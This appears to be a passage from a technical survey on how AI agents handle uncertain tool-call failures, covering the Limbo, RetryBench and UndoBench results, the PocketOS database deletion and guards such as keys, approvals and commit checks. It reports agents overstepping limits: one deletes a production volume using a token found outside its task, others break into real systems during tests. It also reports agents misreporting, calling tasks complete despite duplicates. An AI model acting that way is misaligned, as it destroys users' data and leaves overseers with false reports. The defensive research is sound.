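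Real keys meet the proposition's conditions only for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API can remove a key once it is 24 hours old, and after removal it treats a request with that key as new. An agent that paused on Friday and retried on Monday could therefore charge the customer again, even with the same key. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard for these keys also lets the server set the retention period and does not explain how a client should check that its retries fall within that period.

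Version 1 also saves server errors. If the first attempt returned a 500 error, every repeat with that key returns the same error, so an agent that retries until it gets a success would never stop. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work when it receives the key again. Both versions work only if the agent sent the key with its first attempt, because a key added later cannot identify a request sent without one.

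### How Limbo tests agents

Li, who works at Microsoft, built the Limbo benchmark to test how agents handle these cases. It simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent might have to bill three customers and notify the finance department, or announce a release on two platforms. The instructions for each task end with a request that every action happen exactly once.

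A program injects one of twelve faults into a chosen call. Some are unambiguous, such as a rate limit or a renamed field. The others hide what happened:

- **Timeouts:** the service may not have carried out the request, may have done so already, or may do so later. The delay is either 90 seconds or a random time between 40 seconds and two hours.
- **Misleading errors:** the service returns a code 500, whether or not it has carried out the write.
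- **Partial batches:** the call times out after the service has inserted half the rows.
- **Double delivery:** the network delivers one request twice, and the agent sees an ordinary success.

A ledger records every effect, and a program grades the result from that ledger without a model as a judge. A refunded duplicate still counts as a duplicate, because the service charged the customer twice. The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated human operator, who knows the true state and answers after 15 minutes.

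Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal agent loop and three production harnesses. The replies did not reveal whether the service had carried out the request. When Li compared episodes that differed only in that outcome, the agents' first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical episode.

### Duplicates depend on the kind of fault

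The table shows how often, in percent, agents produced a duplicate when the fault occurred. Li groups six of the nine models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The two weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The ninth, GPT-4.1, did not complete all its episodes, so Li left it out of the averages.

| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
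| Acknowledgement lost | 0.5 | 18 |
| Code 500, but the write took effect | 8 | 47 |
| Request still in flight for 90 seconds | 56 | 70–71 |
| Request delivered twice | 74 | 75 |

Frontier models almost always handled a lost acknowledgement correctly because they checked whether the call had worked before retrying it. This check failed when the request had not yet taken effect. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, checked the list of posts and found nothing. It published the post again and reported the task as completed, and the original appeared at 90 seconds.

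Some agents waited before retrying, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services with slow read-backs, and they counted the documented lag from the moment of the error. If the lag is 180 seconds and the timeout comes at 30 seconds, an agent counting this way reads at 210 seconds. It finds nothing, because a request carried out at 90 seconds becomes visible only at 270.

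GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for requests still in flight, at 25%. In one of its runs, it did not retry a LinkedIn post that had timed out, and the original request went through. Across the models, agents never resent the write in 84 such episodes, and 1% of those episodes produced a duplicate.

The 74% for double delivery is a poor measure of the models' judgement. No error appears, so an agent has no reason to check, and all eight models in the table scored 74% or 75%. The figure mostly reflects how many of Limbo's writes have no protection against repeats.

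Li also measured how much each factor contributed to the explained variation in duplicates. When a read-back could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% and the tool's contract (what the service accepts and guarantees) for 30%. For requests in flight and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The harness made almost no difference.

The low rate for lost acknowledgements depends partly on the instructions. When Li removed the sentence asking for exactly-once execution, duplicates from faults that a read-back could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models in that test and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones. Removing the statements about slow read-backs from the tool descriptions raised the overall duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

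### Why writes without a read-back did better

In Limbo, frontier models duplicated unprotected writes more often when they could check the result afterwards, although a check might seem to make a write safer. They duplicated 28% of writes with an immediate read-back, 31% of those with a delayed one, and 13% of those with none. These figures cover lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, partial batches and requests in flight.

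The difference arose because agents with no way to check asked the human operator in 87% of episodes, while agents with a read-back usually relied on it, even though it could not show a request still in flight. The operator answered after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had gone through.

Despite this, read-backs are worth keeping because they let agents recover from a lost acknowledgement without help. The comparison also rests on a narrow sample, since only one write in Limbo, a post to a simulated version of X, had no read-back. It would be more useful for the service to report whether an earlier request might still take effect. Li recommends that every write come with a status query and a documented maximum delay.

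### Offering a key on every write

In Limbo's ordinary version, only two of the eleven write paths that need a key accept one. Li changed all eleven to accept a key, added a description of the key and left everything else the same. The duplicate rate across faulted episodes fell from 28% to 4%. The table shows the rates for four models. The last column shows the results with a guard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools that attaches keys automatically and checks before a retry.

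| Fault | Ordinary contract | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Code 500, but the write took effect | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Request still in flight | 61 | 9 | 7 |
| Partial batch | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Request delivered twice | 74 | 7 | 0 |

Agents attached a key in 98% of faulted episodes without being specifically told to. When a request was in flight, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused one. In two other cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates. Li suggests that the harness store one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model makes up.

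No software on the agent's side can fully replace this change to the service. Li tested an ideal policy that could see requests in flight, which no real agent can do. It reached only 87% exactly-once success under the ordinary contract, and nearly all its duplicates came from double deliveries of writes without a key. With keys everywhere and the guard, success reached 99%.

A system can also prevent duplicates without being able to determine whether a write happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a test system used idempotency keys but did not check the service after a crash. It produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the write had taken effect, it could not determine whether the write had happened. To find out, the system also needs to query the service's records or safely repeat the request to get its saved result.

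### The price of waiting

If a service does not accept keys, the harness can delay a retry until any earlier request has probably finished. Li tested this with several waiting times. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent achieved exactly-once success when the original request was in flight.

| Policy | 90-second delay | Delay of 40 s to 2 h | Average episode in the second test (minutes) |
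|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99 | not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | 71 | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys accepted everywhere | 91 | 92 | 0.9 |
| Keys and guard | 93 | 94 | 1.5 |

Waiting works well when the delay is short and known. A two-minute wait did better than keys, because agents sometimes used the keys incorrectly. When the delay varied widely, even an hour's wait did worse than keys and made the average episode more than 30 times as long.

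The way Li drew the random delays explains the slow improvement. Their logarithms are spread evenly, so the chance that a delay of *Δ* seconds or less occurs is

ln(*Δ*/40) / ln(7200/40)

Doubling the wait therefore covers only about 13 percentage points more of the possible delays. One hour should cover 87% of them, and it covered 82% of the delays drawn in the experiment. A wait of two hours plus the read-back's lag would have covered them all, so waiting can work here, but it is slow. If a real service publishes no maximum delay, a developer would not know how long to wait.

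### Retries that the model never sees

Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically. Li imitated this with a layer that retried calls up to three times, with increasing pauses, if they timed out, returned a server error or were rate-limited. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every time an unprotected write succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost, the layer created a duplicate by sending the write again before the model could check whether it had worked.

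Automatic retries are safe when they reuse the same idempotency key. Leach describes a Stripe library that retries with such a key, waiting longer before each attempt and varying the wait randomly so that many clients do not all retry at the same time. Developers should therefore check what their library does by default, and turn off automatic retries for writes that do not accept keys.

A person reading the agent's final report would rarely learn of a duplicate. In Limbo's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain operations, although the reporting tool prompted it to list them. Most of these agents had good reason to think they had succeeded, since their last read-back may have come before the original request went through. Checking the service's own records later would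 be more reliable.

### RetryBench: was the retry justified?

A risky retry sometimes turns out well. In the first history of the $120 charge, an agent that retries without checking gets the right result, but only by luck. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore judge the decision separately from its outcome. They call a retry justified if it meets either of two conditions:

- The retry uses the original request's valid key, and the service guarantees that repeating it has no further effect.
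- The evidence rules out every history in which the original took effect or still could.

The benchmark gives a model one decision to make after a timeout, then works out the result for each possible history. The table shows the final number of effects.

| Decision | Original never ran | Original still in flight | Original already took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
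| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first decision is right in every column. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, chose it 40 times out of 40 when the prompt fully explained the rules for keys and supplied the original key. Liu and colleagues then added a line with a second key that offered no protection. The rules stayed the same, but the description of this decoy changed Luna's choices considerably.

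| Description of the decoy | Used the original key | Retried without protection | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

All eleven unprotected retries used the decoy. The third description caused no duplicates, but it made Luna give up on nearly half of the decisions even though a safe option was available. A benchmark that only counted duplicates would give the second and third descriptions the same score.

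Three further wordings of each kind gave similar results. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the text called the decoy a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the text called it just another key string. "Recovery key" might reasonably suggest that the key is meant for this purpose, so the two kinds of wording differ in meaning. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the original key every time in the first set of tests. The study used only four software tasks and turned the models' reasoning off, so it does not show how often a stray key in a log would mislead an agent in practice.

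An agent that is cautious at first may still retry later in a longer task. In a supporting test of single decisions without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved all 128 times. In Limbo, where it had up to 40 calls, the same model duplicated 65% of writes that were still in flight, though the two tests also differed in their tasks and settings.

### Verify-before-retry and its limits

A harness can also enforce the read-back. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that takes over when it is unclear whether a call worked. The wrapper pauses, then runs a check written for that action. If the check finds the full intended result, the wrapper reports success. If the check finds that the result is missing, the wrapper retries with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper checks again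 later.

The check must compare a record's fields as well as confirm that the record exists. An invoice row, for example, may be there but lack its amount.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks: activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Every wrapped run of the first task counted as a success, including those with duplicates, so the success rate did not reflect the remaining duplicates.

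In a smaller comparison, a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs and succeeded in about 80%. The full wrapper did slightly worse, with duplicates in 28% of runs and success in 72%. This difference may be due to chance, since the comparison covered only one task. Still, the benefit seems to come mainly from the check.

Li's first proposition implies that the wrapper cannot detect a request that is still in flight. When Li reproduced the wrapper in Limbo, exactly-once success changed by at most one percentage point for the three stronger models and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest. These models already did most of the checking themselves.

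Li's guard, which builds on the same idea, made one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, less careful. The model was told that the guard would verify before any identical retry. When requests were still in flight, the model then asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends that a harness attach keys silently, or tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

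Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with different tasks in *UndoBench*. Simply retrying after a lost acknowledgement produced duplicates in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash. When every service recognised repeated keys, agents recovered in 97% of the trials they could complete without a fault and produced no duplicates.

Failures in the middle of a longer operation were harder to recover from. In four workflows where a fault left the work half done, retrying failed every time, and so did attaching a key to each call. Checking first recovered 26% of the trials, all in one workflow where the agent could see the half-finished work and complete it. In another, checking did not help because a leftover lock file blocked the next step. Li's second proposition needs the service to resume an interrupted batch because a key on each call doesn't repair a series of calls that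 stopped halfway.

### From planned faults to live services

In these experiments, researchers decide in advance when a fault will occur. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, instead studied failures that agents caused themselves in recorded AppWorld runs. In AppWorld, an agent may write a block of code that adds an item to a cart, creates an address and places an order. If the third step fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites and reruns the whole block.

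In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the recovery caused harm. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of about 25%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 34%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would generally not prevent.

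Their results also raise doubts about letting the model choose the key. In a small test with gpt-oss-20b, the model tended to create a new identifier for the same operation, so the keys did not measurably reduce harm. They cite another study in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries from injected crashes. Limbo's agents changed a key only twice in the tests of in-flight requests. The models and tasks differ, and an agent that rewrites a block of code may treat the new call as a new operation.

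A harness could instead calculate the key from the call's contents, but two identical calls are sometimes both intended. A customer may buy two $120 subscriptions on the same day, and a key based only on the customer and the amount would block the second. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, such keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched necessary writes in 30 episodes. It is safer for the harness to create a key when the agent first decides on an action and keep it with that action.

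None of these studies measures how often the faults occur on live services. Limbo's 56% is the duplicate rate when a request is in flight after a timeout. If that happened to one write in 10,000, an agent with this rate would make about 56 duplicates per million writes from this cause, or about 5,600 if it happened to one in 100. A company could estimate how often this happens on its own services by comparing when its timeouts occur with when the writes appear in the service's records.

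Limbo's operator is also more helpful than most real ones because it always knows the truth and, in most tests, always answers. When Li made the operator unresponsive, the duplicate rate barely changed (26% against 28%), but a person looking at the same incomplete list as the agent could give a wrong answer. Real services may also lose keys, apply them inconsistently or delay requests in ways the simulation does not include.

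## A guessed call in production: the deleted PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with one API call. An idempotency key would not have helped, because the first call did all the damage.

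Two first-hand accounts describe the deletion. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database. Both reproduce the same command, but they differ on what Railway's credentials allow and what happened to the backups.

### From a credential error to a deleted volume

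The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

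Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers, and concedes that Railway did not make the choice of access level obvious. Nobody at PocketOS had checked the token's scope, and neither Crane's nor Abdelwahab's account indicates that the agent did.

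Crane also writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in a single workspace, project or environment. Only a login system for third-party apps limits which operations are allowed. Crane is therefore right that he could not have made a token just for domains, but a token for staging alone should have failed on a production volume.

Railway's API deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. The API documentation did contain a warning that the call permanently deletes all data. A Railway employee quotes it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April.

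Crane thought the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

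Some later reports contain errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is Anysphere's product. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the credential an AWS key, but it was a Railway token according to both first-hand accounts.

### The agent's explanation of itself

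When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had violated its rules. Crane confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion and that the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a code repository, so it applied to a call to a hosting service only by analogy.

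The statement about guessing is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. The model wrote it after the deletion, when its input already included the outcome and the rules, and it was answering a question that implied it had made a mistake. It could have written the same thing even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents sometimes write what will appease the user.

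Tests from before the incident are better evidence of the model's habits. Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in the system card for Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. The PocketOS agent's search for a token fits this pattern, but that does not prove why the agent chose to delete the volume.

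### When one attempt is the whole loss

Trial and error works when an agent can still make a better attempt after a wrong one. The currency tool returns the suspicious 18000 before the agent has filed anything, but `volumeDelete` has already deleted the data by the time the agent gets a reply that could reveal the mistake. A spending limit could have stopped the accounting agent, but it would not have stopped one cheap call.

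If an agent's guesses are right 99% of the time, 100 guesses with a read-only tool will waste about one call on average. With an irreversible tool, 100 guesses have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of causing at least one disaster. Storing successful calls may also make the agent more likely to repeat destructive ones. An agent that had fixed several staging problems by deleting volumes would have a skill for deleting volumes, backed by those successes, and no record of where using it is dangerous.

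Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in July in which Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that the systems were simulated. In the later assessment, Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have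 relied on what the models said they believed. Probing is only as safe as the test environment, so the network itself must block access to outside systems, whatever the prompt says.

### Reading first, dry runs and test copies

The simplest precaution is to start with read-only calls. Before deleting the volume, the agent could have looked up which service and environment used it. This requires extra calls, as reading back each write did in the *Experience Rot* tests.

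Reading may not reveal what a write will do, especially if the documentation is poor. A dry run can show this, because the service reports what would change without changing it. Railway has a similar feature, staged changes, which collects edits and applies them only when the user deploys them. The PocketOS agent bypassed it by calling the API directly. Dry runs slow down work in which one step depends on the result of another, since the agent cannot see the real result until somebody applies the first change.

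An agent can experiment more freely in a copy of the system. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced isolated machines on which an agent can save its state and try several approaches in parallel. Users can also connect these machines to their live databases, but the isolation then no longer protects those databases. Someone has to prepare the copy and keep it realistic, and a fix that works there may still fail in production.

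### Narrow credentials, delayed deletion and approval

A narrow credential limits the damage from any wrong call, including ones nobody foresaw. It also blocks legitimate calls outside its scope until a person issues another credential. Railway now steers agents towards a server that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and covers only the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

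After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay prevents almost no work from being completed, because the agent can carry on while the data remain recoverable. However, the data must be stored for two more days, and anyone who needs them erased promptly has to wait.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command inside the database had deleted its contents. Such a command leaves the volume in place, so the delay never starts.

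Restoring a backup is a more destructive kind of undo because it discards all work done since the backup, which was three months of work in Crane's first attempt. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone.

A person can approve those calls beforehand. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. He also suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed, but an agent could do that by itself. The approval request should come from the service and name the environment that uses the volume, so that the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. If the PocketOS agent had asked to delete "a staging volume", a developer might have agreed.

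An agent that needs approval must wait until a person answers. An agent working overnight that had to ask before every write would stop at the first one, which is a reason to require approval only for irreversible calls.

### Checks at the moment of writing

A check or an approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests commit guards, which check the current state as part of the write. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and prepares to publish it, but another program then changes the snapshot's record. Publishing is still safe if the change is a note for auditors, but not if it records a failed validation.

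A guard that compares version numbers blocks the agent in both cases, while one that checks the necessary conditions, such as "validation passed", blocks it only in the second. The researchers tried 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, with 3,520 scripted decisions per method. The table shows the results in percent.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
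| None | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| The record's version has not changed | 0 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| The necessary conditions still hold | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |
| Conditions hold, with the record locked | 0 | 0 | 89.8 |

The version check prevented every unsafe write but also blocked two-thirds of the safe ones. Checking the conditions blocked no safe writes. Its score of 74.4% is higher than the 54.5% without a guard because the score also counts cases in which another program had already produced the desired result. Locking the record gave the best score, but it did so by making other programs wait until the agent had finished.

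The researchers timed each change to fall just before the write, so 45.5% is not a realistic error rate. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts that used a separate check beforehand ended in an unsafe write.

A guard can enforce only the conditions that someone has written. The researchers also tested five dangerous actions that the conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The guard that checked conditions allowed all five, while the version check caught three. At PocketOS, a version check would probably have allowed the deletion, because nothing suggests that the volume had changed. A guard would have needed an explicit condition that no production service was using the volume to block the deletion.

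The harness should also record the version itself. When the guard relied on the version number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

An agent may try again after a block. Four small open models attempted another unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 5.2% when they learned that a condition had failed and saw the current state, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition.

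### SkillHarness: storing the limits with the skill

Limits can also go into the agent's memory. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, point out that a skill learned from a successful attempt may contain an unsafe step that happened to do no harm. Their system, for agents that operate websites and desktop programs, stores each general strategy with what worked, lessons from failures, and conditions that must hold before the agent uses the strategy. For example, the user might have to consent before the agent submits their data. If a condition fails, the agent plans the step again without the stored procedure.

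The researchers reviewed the skills that three systems had learned, using the safety policies of a benchmark for web agents.

| System | Skills learned | Unsafe skills | Share unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI, which learns from successful attempts | 16 | 12 | 75.0 |
| SkillWeaver, which practises on its own tasks | 39 | 17 | 43.6 |
| SkillHarness | 46 | 1 | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a 57.1% reduction, but that figure is the average gap in percentage points. The share of unsafe skills fell by about 95% or more relative to either of the other systems.

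The limits did not reduce how much work the agent completed in these tests. On the same benchmark, the agent completed 38.9% of tasks with SkillHarness, 21.3% with ASI and 17.5% without skills. It completed 31.3%, 17.5% and 14.2% of tasks, respectively, without breaking a policy, so some of SkillHarness's successes still broke one. On a second benchmark, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, removing the limits lowered task success from 79.8% to 76.2% and raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 1.2% to 10.8%.

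The system first needs up to 30 rounds of practice per website and a written safety policy. Without the policy, it does not save the risks it detects. Chen and colleagues also found that unfamiliar risks can still get past the stored limits. An agent that had practised only in staging would have no limit on deleting production volumes unless the written policy included one.
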